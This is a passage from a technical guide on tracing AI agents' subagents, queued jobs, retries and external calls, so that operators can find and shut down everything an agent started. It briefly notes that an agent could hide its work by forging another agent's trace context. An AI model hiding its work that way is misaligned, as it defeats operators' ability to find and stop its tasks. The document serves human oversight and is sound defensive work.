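The same links can provide a warning. After the search, a program can check each span it found for a parent or a link that leads outside R's tree:

```
for each span s in visited without root:
    for each cause in s.parent and s.links:
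        if cause is not in visited:
            mark s as shared
```

C's links to the other agent's messages lead outside the tree, so the program marks C as shared. It would also mark a job that a queue delivered through a web request, because the delivery span is outside the tree too, so a mark is a reason for someone to look before pressing stop. For C, the operator might let the batch finish and then cancel D, which has 45 days to wait.

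Batches can also add false entries further down. Suppose C started one follow-up job for each of its five messages instead of scheduling D. If a single span covered the whole batch, all five jobs would be connected to it, and the search from R would return them all, although two resulted from the other agent's messages. If the worker created a separate "Process" span for each message, the search would return only the three jobs that resulted from A's messages. Separate spans wouldn't make C any safer to kill, because all five messages would still be in the same process.

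## How agent platforms record subagents and tool calls

A search from R returns a list of spans, and most of them will be model calls, web requests and database queries. An operator who wants to stop agents has to pick out the few that represent agents. Parent fields and links connect spans but don't describe them, so programs also have to agree on names and attributes. A group within OpenTelemetry has been defining these for generative AI since April 2024, according to OpenObserve, a monitoring company.

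### Spans for agents and tools

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines five kinds of span:

| Span | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | setting up an agent, usually at a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` (client) | a call to an agent that usually runs in another process |
| `invoke_agent` (internal) | a run of an agent inside the caller's own process |
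| `invoke_workflow` | a run that takes several agents through steps fixed in code |
| `execute_tool` | one tool call |

Calls to the language model have their own spans, such as `chat`.

Three attributes identify the agent being called: `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which gives the conversation or session that the call belongs to. OpenTelemetry requires a span for calling an agent to include the operation type and the AI provider, but it requires the agent ID only "if applicable" and the conversation ID only "when available". None of the three attributes identifies the caller, so only the parent field records who started the agent.

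Suppose A runs inside R's process and B runs on another machine. With the `gen_ai.` prefix left out, a fully instrumented system could produce this tree:

```
invoke_agent coordinator          INTERNAL  agent.id=R  conversation.id=c1
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool start_subagent
│  └─ invoke_agent researcher     INTERNAL  agent.id=A  conversation.id=c2
│     ├─ chat
│     └─ execute_tool send_messages
└─ execute_tool call_remote_agent
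   └─ invoke_agent builder        CLIENT    agent.id=B
      └─ invoke_agent builder     INTERNAL  agent.id=B  conversation.id=c3
         ├─ chat
         └─ execute_tool run_command
```

B appears twice because R's program records the call and B's program records the run, so counting `invoke_agent` spans would give four agents instead of three. Recording both is still useful because R's client span remains if B's machine sends no spans. The span's name shows that an agent received the call and may have started more work, whereas an ordinary web request with no span below it could have been a simple question.

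The tree ends at the tool calls, so it doesn't show what happens to A's three messages after `send_messages` puts them on the queue or what script F does after `run_command` starts it.

### Names that may still change

All of these conventions have the status "Development", so OpenTelemetry can still change them. A news page claimed in June 2026 that they had been stabilised, but OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support this. Greptime (2026), a database company that reviewed the releases, found that the agent and MCP conventions were still in Development in May. Later copies of the specification, which include `invoke_workflow`, have the same status. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to its page *Moved*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks even the spans for ordinary model calls as "Development", though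 OpenObserve describes them as mature.

The names have changed several times. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` into its two forms. OpenTelemetry says existing instrumentation from version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep sending the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. One store can therefore contain both sets, and a query for the new names would miss agents traced by an older library. These changes don't affect the connections, which are stored in the parent fields.

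### Passing context to tools and to other makers' agents

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests to tools and data sources. Some MCP servers are websites, while others run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it directly, without HTTP headers. A trace context that has to reach both kinds must travel inside the message. The Model Context Protocol uses a field called `_meta` for this. If A sends its queue messages through an MCP server, its request could contain:

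```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "send_messages",
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
  }
}
```

Programs can choose whether to send trace context. When they do, the keys are `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, and the values follow the W3C formats. The protocol's changelog lists this rule as a minor change that documents what some implementations already did.

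Support varies between the official software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the guide for the Ruby version, guarantees that the three keys reach the tool's code unaltered, but the developer must connect them to a tracing system. For the Python version, Kludex (2026) proposed code that writes the context into each request and creates spans on both sides. Even with that code, nothing is stored until someone configures OpenTelemetry.

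Programs need to agree on where to put the keys as well as on their format. The same convention was considered for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, because one program might write `_meta.traceparent` while another read `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Their traces would then be unconnected even though both programs supported tracing. A similar mismatch is possible with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends `traceparent` to web-based MCP servers as an HTTP header, so a server that reads only `_meta` would miss it.

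Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for calls between agents from different makers. Its messages usually travel over HTTP, so R can attach `traceparent` to an A2A call as it would to any web request. The call works without it, and the remote agent's operator decides whether to continue the trace. A2A also gives each piece of remote work its own task ID. If R's program writes that ID into its client span, R's operator can tell the remote operator which task to cancel even if the trace breaks.

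### Claude Code and the Claude Platform

Claude Code creates a span for each user prompt, containing the model calls and tool calls made in response. When the agent starts a subagent through its Agent tool, the subagent's calls appear below the span for that tool call. Anthropic describes the result as the full delegation chain in one trace. The subagent has no span of its own, so A would appear only as a group of operations below one of R's tool calls. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code sets the conversation ID but not the agent's name, which Honeycomb suggests adding afterwards.

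Tracing in Claude Code is in beta and off by default. Even when it is on, if the trace store is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the data is dropped by default, without an error in the application. Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds unless someone changes the interval, so killing the process loses any spans it hasn't sent yet. An operator who kills R abruptly may therefore lose the record of what R started last.

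An agent can also start another agent from the command line. When tracing is active, Claude Code gives each command it runs the current trace context in an environment variable, a named setting that a program can pass to the programs it starts. Suppose R runs in Claude Code and starts B, a second copy of Claude Code. In non-interactive mode, B reads the variable and its spans become children of R's. In interactive mode, B ignores the variable to avoid using a value it inherited by accident. Claude Code doesn't pass on the OpenTelemetry variables that contain its export settings, so even when B reads the trace context, it might send no spans unless a settings file specifies where to send them.

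Claude Code also sends trace context to Anthropic's API and saves the returned identifier as a span link, an early use of W3C's planned return channel. The link points forwards, so a search that reverses every link would get its direction wrong. By default, Claude Code sends none of this context if a company routes its model requests through its own proxy. The same setting controls the header for MCP servers and the variable for commands, so adding a proxy could break all three kinds of connection.

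Anthropic extended trace export to the rest of its platform in October 2026. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the public beta covers the Messages API, Anthropic's software development kits and its hosted agent service, Managed Agents. According to Honeycomb, these traces follow OpenTelemetry's names for generative AI, whereas Claude Code's span names begin with `claude_code`. A company that uses Claude Code alongside these services therefore has to search for both sets of names.

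The record also depends on the tracing product. In August 2026, LangChain's integration for Managed Agents recorded only the top-level events of a session, because subagents report through a separate stream. If R ran on Managed Agents with this integration, the record would omit all the work A and B did themselves.

### OpenAI and Cloudflare

OpenAI's Agents API divides an agent's work into sessions and turns. A session can last through many requests, and a turn is one cycle of work within it. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes one trace for each turn and gives a recorded example of a 97-second turn in which a root agent started two subagents. The trace has 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. Unlike in Claude Code, each subagent has its own span, directly below the root agent's. The two tool calls that started the subagents are also directly below the root agent's span, so the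 parent fields show that the root agent started both subagents, but not which call started which.

OpenAI builds the trace only after the turn ends. That is fine for an audit, but the session's live events are the better lineage record for an operator who wants to stop R during a long turn. One event gives the ID of each new subagent as soon as it exists, and the entry for the creation request contains the ID of the agent that made the request, as OpenAI explains in its guide to subagents. "Completed" on such a request means only that the subagent exists, not that it has finished. Programs can also list a session's subagents and their turns through the API calls in OpenAI's *Observability and usage*.

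Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its own network, also makes one trace per turn. An `invoke_agent` span covers the turn, and a subagent's work appears below the operation that called it. Cloudflare advises customers to use these traces for debugging and warns that they are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". It creates spans automatically for only some agent frameworks. Customers who use other frameworks have to write the code that creates the spans.

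### An agent can outlast its traces

R runs for several days. If its platform makes one trace per turn, R has many root spans, and a search from one of them finds only what R started in that turn and what descended from it. Suppose R starts A in its first turn and B in its second. Even if every connection is recorded, a search from the first turn finds only A, C, D and H, four of the eight descendants. To find all eight, the search has to start from all of R's turns.

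A conversation ID can connect separate traces. Claude Code puts a session ID on its spans for the same purpose, and OpenAI lets customers download every trace in a session. But under OpenTelemetry, instrumentation should set the conversation ID only when it is readily available. If an application manages its own conversation history, its developers may add the ID, but they don't have to. A home-made agent could therefore produce a series of traces with no shared ID.

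Some platforms avoid the problem by using longer traces. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, Docker Agent passes the trace context along so that a whole run, including hand-offs to subagents, forms one tree. Tracing is also optional in Docker Agent.

A conversation ID is a poor substitute for a root identifier. In the tree above, each of the three agents has its own conversation ID, so without the parent fields, a search for R's ID finds neither A nor B. On another platform, all three might share one ID. A search would then return all three, but the ID wouldn't show which one is R.

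The agent ID has a different weakness, because its meaning varies between platforms. Cloudflare uses it for one installation of an agent, such as `booking-agent-production`. Anthropic's *Sessions* describes separate IDs in Managed Agents for an agent's definition (its model and tools) and for each session, which contains a copy of that definition. If 200 sessions use the same definition and one misbehaves, a list of sessions matching the definition's ID would include all 200, giving a precision of 0.5 percent.

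Agents can also create other agents without running them. If R creates an agent at a remote service, R's trace contains a `create_agent` span. Another program might first run that agent a month later in a separate trace, so only the agent ID would connect the run to R. Whether the run counts as R's descendant is debatable, since R didn't start it, but an operator shutting R down would still want to know about it.

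### Handing over control

When R starts A, R waits for the result or continues with other work, and remains in charge. In a *handover*, R instead passes the whole conversation to another agent and stops. A customer service agent might do this when a question about a bill turns into a complaint. Let S be the agent that takes over. If R started S, then S is R's descendant, but a framework could record the handover in either of two ways:

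```
S below R:                     S beside R:

invoke_agent R                 invoke_workflow support
└─ invoke_agent S              ├─ invoke_agent R
                               └─ invoke_agent S
```

In the second arrangement, a search from R doesn't find S. If an operator then stops R, which has already finished, S continues the conversation. A search from the workflow would find S, along with everything else the workflow started. None of OpenTelemetry's five span kinds represents a handover, so the trace looks the same as if the workflow had started the two agents one after the other. A company can record the handover by adding a span link from S to R with an attribute such as `relation=handed_over_by`.

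Messages to an existing agent are another borderline case, because they can give it new work without creating an agent. In OpenAI's recorded example, one subagent used a tool to send input to another agent. If R tells a long-running agent to delete some files, the turn that deletes them is a task R started, although the agent isn't R's descendant. The operator should cancel the turn and leave the agent running.

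### The identifier a stop command needs

No platform described here stops an agent by its span ID. The table shows what each identifier would let an operator do.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Use in stopping B |
|---|---|---|
| Span ID | one operation | none, except to look up other attributes |
| Trace ID | often one turn | finds related spans, but stops nothing |
| Agent ID | a definition or an installation | may affect unrelated sessions |
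| Session ID | one run, which may include subagents | reaches the session that B belongs to |
| Subagent or thread ID | one subagent within a session | can single out B |

On OpenAI's platform, an application uses the session ID to retrieve or delete a session. To stop current work while keeping the conversation, OpenAI recommends cancelling the active turn. Subagents have their own IDs. In Managed Agents, a session thread ID directs a message to a particular subagent. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no standard attribute for any of these subagent IDs. The conversation ID may match the platform's session ID, but the conventions don't guarantee that a stop command will accept it.

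The program that starts a subagent can solve this by writing the platform's own identifiers into the span, together with the name of the platform and the account. For B, the attributes could be, for example, `stop.platform`, `stop.account`, `stop.session` and `stop.subagent`. R's program should record them on its own side of the call, so that the operator has them even if B sends no spans.

An agent that shares a process with its parent is harder to stop on its own. A runs inside R's process, so ending that process stops both, and only the agent framework can stop A alone. The "internal" label on A's span is evidence that they share a process, but not proof, because OpenTelemetry bases the label partly on where such an agent usually runs. Subagents on OpenAI's platform also share the main agent's files and command-line tools, so shutting down that environment affects all of them.

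Cancelling a subagent with the right identifier may not stop it immediately. In Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, the cancel command takes a subagent's identifier and signals it to stop at its next safe point. The command returns "cancel requested", so the operator has to check later whether the subagent has stopped. Until then, the subagent can still start new tasks, so the operator should repeat the search for descendants after confirming that the last agent has stopped.

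## Queues, delayed jobs and retries

The tool call that sends A's messages ends as soon as they are on the queue. Job C may start seconds or hours later, on a machine that has never exchanged anything with A. A *producer* (here A) sends each message, a *broker* stores and delivers it, and a *consumer* (here the worker that runs C) acts on it. C's span can point back to A only if the trace context travels with the message and every program on the route passes it on.

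OpenTelemetry advises producers to attach the context in a way that programs in between can't change. It doesn't yet specify where in the message the context should go, because the standards for two messaging protocols, AMQP and MQTT, aren't stable yet. For now, the location depends on the messaging system.

### From producer to consumer

Apache Kafka, a broker built for large volumes of messages, lets producers attach headers to each message, so a message can carry `traceparent` in the same form as a web request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Kafka* uses the same "Create" and "Send" spans as its general messaging conventions. A producer without instrumentation doesn't attach `traceparent`, but Kafka still delivers its messages.

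SQS, the queue service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a reserved field for trace context called `AWSTraceHeader`. According to AWS's *Message metadata for Amazon SQS*, the field accepts only the format of X-Ray, Amazon's own tracing product. A program that uses W3C's format has to rewrite the identifiers before sending a message:

```
W3C:    00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
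X-Ray:  Root=1-0af76519-16cd43dd8448eb211c80319c;Parent=b7ad6b7169203331;Sampled=1
```

The field doesn't count towards the message size limit, so leaving it out doesn't free up space. If developers leave it out but use the X-Ray SDK, the SDK attaches one context to the whole request that sends the messages to SQS, so A's three messages would share it.

On the receiving end, AWS restores the context automatically only for Lambda, its service for running short functions on demand. Any other consumer has to request the field from SQS by name, read the identifiers and put them into its own span. AWS's sample code does this only for the first message it receives. C takes five messages at once, so if its programmers adapted the sample without noticing this, C would join the trace of whichever agent's message came first.

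Celery, a job library for Python, keeps its own record of which job called which. Celery's *Message Protocol* includes the headers `parent_id` and `root_id`. According to Celery's *Tasks*, `parent_id` holds the ID of the Celery job that called the current one. `root_id` holds the ID of the first job in the workflow. Both work with tracing switched off. But A is an agent, and unless it also runs as a Celery job, these headers can connect D to C but can't connect either of them to A.

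OpenTelemetry's instrumentation for Celery can supply the missing connection by putting the trace context into the message headers. The worker then uses that context as the parent of the job's span. The instrumentation also writes Celery's job ID into the producer's span, so if the worker's spans never arrive, an operator can still take the ID from A's trace and search the workers' logs for it. Developers have to start the instrumentation after the worker process has started. Otherwise, the component that sends spans in batches may fail, and jobs would run normally without appearing in the trace store.

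Some messages also pass through a bridge, a program that reads from one broker and writes to another. A bridge from Kafka to SQS has to copy the headers as well as the payload and convert the trace context to X-Ray's format. If it copies only the payload, C becomes the root of a new trace. If the bridge also has its own instrumentation, it attaches its own context and C looks like work that the bridge started, which is more misleading.

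### Jobs in tables and on timers

Many applications keep waiting jobs in an ordinary database table. A program inserts a row with the job's name, its arguments and the time to run it, and a worker checks the table regularly and runs whatever is due. Rows have no headers, so the context is lost unless a developer has added columns for it.

Instrumenting the database doesn't solve this. It adds a span to C's trace for the insertion of D's row, but nothing in the row refers to that span, so when the worker reads the row 45 days later, D starts with no parent. With Celery, C can instead send D's message immediately, with an `eta` header that gives the time to run D. The message can then carry the context until D runs.

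Timers are harder to trace than delayed jobs. Celery's scheduler, beat, starts jobs at regular intervals. Celery's *Periodic Tasks* explains that beat normally reads its schedule from the application's settings but can also read it from a database. An agent with access to that database could add an entry. When the entry falls due, beat sends the message, so beat is the producer and the job has no connection to the agent. To preserve the connection, the agent's tool would have to save the agent's identifiers in the entry, and the scheduler would have to copy them into every message it sends for that entry.

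An operator also needs to stop the schedule entry itself, because it can start more jobs after the existing ones are cancelled. A list of an agent's descendants should therefore include schedule entries, even though an entry is an instruction to start tasks, not a task itself. If two copies of beat run the same schedule by mistake, each entry produces duplicate jobs, and the operator has to find both.

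### When a job runs again

Workers and brokers often repeat work that has failed. What the trace shows depends on which program repeats it:

| Kind of retry | Span for the new attempt | Parent or link | Likely error in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop inside the worker | only if the instrumentation covers each attempt | same as the first attempt | one operation hides several jobs |
| redelivery by the broker | new span | same message context as before | one job counted twice |
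| Celery's own `retry` | new span | the failed attempt | one job looks like several generations |
| replay from a dead-letter queue | new span | the old context if it survives, otherwise none | a job counted as new, or missed |

Retrying in a loop inside the worker sends no new message, so all attempts use the context already in memory. Suppose C inserts D's row and the database saves it, but the confirmation gets lost. C treats the insertion as failed and tries again, so the table has two rows and D will run twice. If one span covers the whole loop, the trace appears to show a single delayed job. If each attempt has its own span, the trace shows one failure and one success. An operator could reasonably ignore the failure, even though that attempt created a job.

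A broker redelivers a message if the worker handling it disappears before acknowledging it. The second worker receives the same headers, so its span has the same parent as the first worker's span, or a link to the same sender. An operator can tell that the two attempts belong to one job from the message ID, which OpenTelemetry recommends recording on spans that handle a single message.

But a worker that crashes may lose its span before sending it, and a search along parent links then misses anything that C's first attempt started. The gap is hard to notice because the second attempt records a complete span, so C still appears in the list.

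How to stop a job also depends on when the worker acknowledges its message. By default, a Celery worker acknowledges a message just before running the job, so a job that has started doesn't run again. For jobs that can safely run twice, developers can set `acks_late`, which delays the acknowledgement until the job has finished. If the machine then loses power, another worker runs the job again. If an administrator kills only the process running the job, the worker still acknowledges the message, because Celery's developers assume that someone who deliberately kills a job doesn't want it to restart. A setting can reverse this behaviour. With `acks_late` on, killing the job's process is therefore a more dependable way to stop it than switching off the machine. Switching off the machine also sends any messages that the worker had reserved but not started to other workers.

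Celery's `retry` function works differently from redelivery. The failed job sends a new message with the same job ID, by default with a three-minute delay. Judging by the code of OpenTelemetry's instrumentation, this message carries the context of the failed attempt, so the attempts form a chain:

```
apply_async/job                 A sends the job
└─ run/job                      first attempt
   └─ apply_async/job           the first attempt asks for a retry
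      └─ run/job                second attempt, same job ID
```

Celery allows three retries by default, so a job that needs all of them produces a chain of eight spans, each the child of the one before. If each span has a 0.99 probability of reaching the store, independently of the others, a search along parent links finds the last attempt 92 percent of the time. After a redelivery, the search would need only the sender's span and the attempt's own, and would succeed 98 percent of the time. An operator can use the shared job ID to combine the attempts into one entry. Celery's messages also carry a count of earlier retries, which shows how many attempts should be recorded.

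No process is running the job during the three-minute delay, so an operator who checks the process list then would conclude that the job had stopped.

### Replay from a dead-letter queue

A broker can set aside messages that have failed too often in a *dead-letter queue*. Engineers commonly fix the underlying fault and then send the messages back for another attempt, which AWS calls a redrive. According to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, SQS treats the returned messages as new and gives each one a new message ID and arrival time. The message ID therefore can't link the attempts before and after a redrive, as it can after an ordinary redelivery, and a count by message ID would count one job as two.

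If the trace header survives the redrive, the new attempt still points to A. Companies that rely on this should test it with their own message. They should also check any scripts that engineers use instead of the built-in function, because a script that resends only the body of each failed message would drop the context, as a badly written bridge does.

SQS cannot always determine where a message in a dead-letter queue came from. If another program put the message there directly, the redrive can fail with the error "CouldNotDetermineMessageSource", and AWS tells customers to choose a destination by hand. To preserve lineage, whoever sends such a message should include the name of the original queue as well as the trace context.

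Dead-letter queues are easy to overlook in a shutdown because nothing in them is running. Suppose an operator stops R, A and C while two of A's messages are in the dead-letter queue. A week later, an engineer who knows nothing about R replays the queue after an unrelated fault, and A's work starts again. The new span should keep its connection to A, which caused the job, and separately record the engineer's replay as the cause of this attempt.

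SQS counts each viewing of a message in its web console as a delivery, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon SQS dead-letter queue and DLQ redrive issues*. An investigator who opens A's messages often enough will therefore move them to the dead-letter queue. Because the delivery count includes these viewings, the investigator can't use it to determine how many times a worker tried the job.

### False roots and legitimate roots

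A job that loses its context at any of these points appears in the trace store as a root, even though an agent or a user started it. Its spans look the same as those of a legitimate root, such as a nightly clean-up that no request caused.

In September 2026, engineers at TikTok and ByteDance published *Backstitch*, a study of false roots in the system behind their large short-video platform. It reports that 673 of the 1,133 services in a July 2025 snapshot, or 59 percent, lost context in at least one place. The breaks had gone unnoticed because requests still succeeded and the software still passed its tests.

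The engineers also inspected 1,088 calls that looked like roots. Only 15.6 percent were parts of a user's request that had lost their context, while 53.3 percent were legitimately separate. Another 20.2 percent came from mismatches in configuration or duration, and 10.8 percent came from helper programs that had no identity of their own in the records. If an operator added every unexplained root to R's list for safety, most of the additions would be wrong, and stopping those calls would interrupt timers and maintenance work.

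The proportions might be different for someone tracing an agent. The 53.3 percent includes work that programmers had detached from a request on purpose. Detaching it is correct for engineers who want to know what a user was waiting for, but if an agent started that work, it still descends from the agent and the operator needs it on the list. Some of the mismatches could matter too. In one type, the context reached the new task, but the tracing library discarded the connection because the parent had already finished. Delayed jobs are especially prone to this fault.

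The engineers built a system around a coding agent to separate the two kinds of root. The system first runs the service in a test environment with no traffic and records which calls the service makes by itself. Then it sends the suspected requests. A root that appears only with the requests probably belongs to them. The agent reads the source code backwards from that call to find the last place that had the context and the first place that didn't, then proposes a small change. After the change, the same requests must still produce the call, but no longer as a root, and unrelated work must not have picked up the request's context. Engineers review each change before release.

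The team followed 240 repaired calls in 16 services. In the two weeks before the repairs went live, 90.46 percent of the daily observations of these calls showed a break, compared with 4.69 percent from one to four weeks afterwards. The calls kept appearing in the measurements at nearly the same rate, so the drop wasn't merely due to the work stopping. But the team chose the 240 calls from repairs already confirmed in production, which guaranteed much of the improvement. In the system's unsupervised mode, where the results were less selective, 192 of 280 deployed repairs (69 percent) worked.

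Across the wider system, the break rate fell from 20.12 to 8.55 percent in 112 days. This rate counts kinds of call, each defined by the calling service, the service called and the method used, and excludes roots that the company had labelled as needing no repair. The engineers don't credit the whole decline to their repairs, since traffic, manual fixes and ordinary software releases also changed the system in that period. Results also varied by programming language, and in Java services the rate fell only from 63 to 58 percent.

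The engineers also weighted each kind of call by its traffic, which lowered the final rate to 1.87 percent. Rare calls therefore broke more often than common ones, which makes an agent that does unusual work harder to trace. As a rough illustration, if each connection below R breaks independently, a search would reach a task three connections away 94 percent of the time at a rate of 1.87 percent, but only 76 percent at a rate of 8.55 percent.

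Repairing some breaks also revealed others. In the part of the system that serves the main video feed, the first search found 586 services with breaks. The second found 637 more, partly because restored context had made deeper calls visible. By the sixth search, the number found had fallen to 37. A company that checks its own records only once will probably underestimate how many connections are missing.

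Replaying an agent's run to find its lost descendants would be risky because the agent might act differently the second time or repeat harmful actions. A company can instead test its queues in advance by sending a labelled message through each one and checking that the label appears on the worker's span. The TikTok and ByteDance engineers did something similar for some services when they added a test header to incoming requests and checked whether it came out at the other end.

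### Why not copy the context everywhere?

A simple remedy for false roots would be to copy the current context into every new job, thread and timer. *Backstitch* argues against this and asks three questions at each handoff:

- *Causality*: does the later work belong to the request that was running when it was created?
- *Lifetime*: may it continue after that request ends or someone cancels it?
- *Attribution*: does it belong to one request, to several or to none?

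A timer that copies the context in which it was created can misrecord causality. For example, a service might schedule an hourly clean-up when it is first used, and R might be the first user. If the timer copies R's context, every later clean-up will be falsely recorded as a descendant of R for as long as the service runs.

The object that holds the trace identifiers may also hold other instructions, such as the deadline and cancellation signal in a Go context. If C has a deadline of ten minutes and passes its whole context to D, that deadline will have expired long before D starts, and D may stop immediately. D should keep the record of its ancestry and drop the deadline. Go's `context.WithoutCancel` function does this by keeping the data in a context and removing the cancellation.

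The repair is correct, but it means that cancelling C no longer stops D, because D doesn't receive C's cancellation signal. An operator who needs to shut down jobs protected this way can find them only through a lineage record.

If C copied the context of one message in its mixed batch, and that context also carried an identity, C would do the other agent's work under the wrong name. The study's rules for such batches forbid picking one request's context arbitrarily.

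These judgements seem to be harder than finding the broken code. The engineers tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 78 breaks that people had already repaired. It changed the code in the right place for all 78, both with the full system and without the written guidance on which repair suits which handoff. Without that guidance, though, its changes were clearly wrong for at least 39 breaks. In ten of these, the code was a repeating loop and Codex used a repair meant for a different kind of work.

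### What happens to C and D

Suppose the operator decides to stop R ten days after C ran. D still has 35 days to wait, so it has no span yet and is recorded only as a row in the job table. Searching the trace store will not find it, even if the queue and the worker pass context on perfectly.

If A's messages carried no context, C is a false root, so the operator's list omits C and nobody has a reason to look for jobs that C scheduled. If the messages carried context but D's row has no column for it, the operator finds C and may learn from C's span that C inserted a row, but has to work out which one. If both the messages and the row carry context, the operator can get from R to D.

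A crash makes this harder. Suppose C's first attempt inserts D's row but crashes before acknowledging the messages, and its span never reaches the store. A second attempt then inserts another row, D2. If each row contains only a `traceparent`, the operator can trace D2 back to a stored span but can't do the same for D, whose span is missing. The operator therefore deletes only D2, and D still runs on day 45.

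A root identifier in the job table avoids this. Each of C's jobs needs two, one for each agent, and they fit best in a separate table with one row for each pair of job and root. The operator can then find every waiting job that came from R:

```
SELECT jobs.id, jobs.run_at
FROM jobs
JOIN job_roots ON job_roots.job_id = jobs.id
WHERE job_roots.root = 'R' AND jobs.status = 'waiting';
```

The query returns both D and D2. The operator should run it only after A and C have stopped and A's messages have left both the main queue and the dead-letter queue, because a late redelivery could insert a third row. The `job_roots` table also lists the other agent as a root of both jobs, so the operator should ask that agent's owner before deleting the jobs.

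## Calls to services run by someone else

R's operator can query the job table because it belongs to R's company. Job E is harder to find because its process, its logs and any spans it produced are on an outside company's machines, which the operator can't search.

B's client span still shows that the call took place. What else the operator can find out depends on what each company did with the trace context:

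| At the boundary | What the outside company stores | Can it find E from the trace ID in B's span? |
|---|---|---|
| B's company removes the context | no reference to B | no |
| The outside company ignores the context | no reference to B, unless its web server logs the headers | usually not |
| The outside company starts a new trace | a new trace ID, perhaps with a link to B's span | only if it kept the link |
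| The outside company continues the trace in its own store | R's trace ID and B's span ID | yes |

In all four cases, R's operator sees B's client span with nothing below it, so it is worth asking the outside company to search for the trace ID before assuming the connection is lost.

Callers cut the trace mainly for privacy. W3C requires tracing software that receives a `traceparent` to send one with its own outgoing requests, but either company may restart the trace, which replaces the identifiers. This removes the risk that someone will use the header to link requests. W3C still asks vendors to keep restarts rare so that different tracing products can work together, and suggests that companies decide which connections they trust. For example, a company might restart traces only for authentication requests that cross its boundary. W3C's advice on `tracestate` is stricter, and says application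 owners should either keep confidential information out of the header or omit the header from requests to external systems.

B's company can restart the trace without losing the connection if it saves the old and new identifiers together:

```
trace ID inside the company      0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c
B's client span                  00f067aa0ba902b7
trace ID sent to the provider    4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736
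```

If B's company uses a new trace ID for every outside call, the provider can't use trace IDs to work out which calls came from the same agent run. R's operator can still look up the ID that B sent and ask the provider to search for it.

The provider has its own reasons to restart traces. W3C warns that if a public service continues every trace that a caller has flagged for recording, a malicious caller could overload the service with tracing work, run up its monitoring bill, or reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data is useless. It suggests limiting how much the service records and treating authenticated callers differently from anonymous ones. A provider can still use the flag to record the same requests as its customer did, which helps the customer investigate problems. But the flag is only a recommendation to the provider, and the customer still needs some way to see the provider's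 records.

### Forged and copied identifiers

The `traceparent` header is unsigned plain text, so anyone who has seen R's identifiers can send them, including a supplier, an engineer with access to the logs, or another agent.

Forged identifiers can add unrelated tasks to an agent's list or hide genuine ones. If someone attaches R's trace ID and span ID to 20 unrelated requests, a perfect search for R's descendants returns 28 tasks, of which only 8 are genuine. Precision falls to 29 percent, and an operator who stops everything on the list interrupts 20 unrelated tasks. B could also hide its work by putting another agent's trace context into its call to the provider. E would then appear on that agent's list instead of R's.

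An agent can also copy a trace header by accident. If a coding agent pasted the example header from W3C's specification into a script, every run of that script would end up in the same trace.

The provider can check a received identifier against the account that made the request, which it usually knows from the caller's API key. A request that names B as its parent but comes from another company's account is suspect. This check doesn't distinguish between agents that share a key, and it fails if someone has stolen the key.

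The evidence is better when each company's records refer to the other's. Suppose E's span records B's client span as its parent, and B's client span contains the job ID that the provider returned for E. A forger can copy B's span ID into their own request, but can't add the resulting job ID to B's span without access to B's trace store. The connection is about as reliable as the two companies' control over their own records.

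### What to save about an outside call

Services that run long jobs usually return a job ID when they accept a job, and many also give each request its own ID. R's operator can use the job ID, like an A2A task ID, to check on E or cancel it. The request ID helps the provider find the original call in its logs. B's instrumentation should save both IDs in the client span.

Both IDs arrive in the response, though. If the connection fails after the provider has accepted the job, E runs but B never receives E's ID. B's span records an error, and an operator reading the trace could reasonably conclude that E never started.

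An *idempotency key* covers this gap. It is an identifier that the caller generates and sends with the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat. If B sends the same key again, a provider that supports such keys returns the original job instead of starting a second one. The key also gives the operator an identifier that exists before E does. B's program should save the key in a database before making the call. Instrumentation normally sends a span to the store only after the operation ends, so a crash during the call would lose a key recorded only in the span.

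To find out whether E exists, it is safer for the operator to ask the provider to look up the key than to repeat the request. A repeat would start the job if the first request never arrived or if the provider has since discarded the key.

Agents make these keys harder to use correctly. An ordinary program that retries a failed call can send the same key automatically. If a language model calls a tool again after an error, the tool's code can't distinguish a retry from a request for a second job. The tool could require the model to label each intended job and then build the key from that label, but the model could still give the same job a new label.

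Many providers can also report the end of a job by sending a request, known as a callback or webhook, to an address that the customer supplies. B's program can put a random identifier in that address and save the identifier before calling the provider. R's company can then connect the callback to B even if the provider has discarded the trace context. The company can also trace any work that the callback starts internally back through B, which would otherwise look as if the provider had started it. Anyone who learns the address can send a false callback, so the company should also check the provider's signature if there is one.

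During a shutdown, E may finish after R, A and B have stopped, and its callback could start new tasks. The operator should keep the callback address open but set it to record callbacks without acting on them. Closing the address would also prevent new tasks, but the operator would lose the evidence that E had finished. If no callback arrives, E may still be running or the message may have failed.

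The provider's audit log is the only one of these records that doesn't depend on B's instrumentation. It typically lists requests by account or API key, so a company that gives each agent run its own key can see what that run did there. If all the agents share one key, the list includes every agent's requests. Not every provider offers an audit log, and some logs cover changes to an account but not ordinary jobs.

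For job E, R's company might hold this record:

```
provider            outside company
API key             key 17, issued only for R's run
idempotency key     R-B-report-1        saved before the call
callback path       /callbacks/c81e72   saved before the call
request ID          req-5102            from the response
job ID              job-8842            from the response
```

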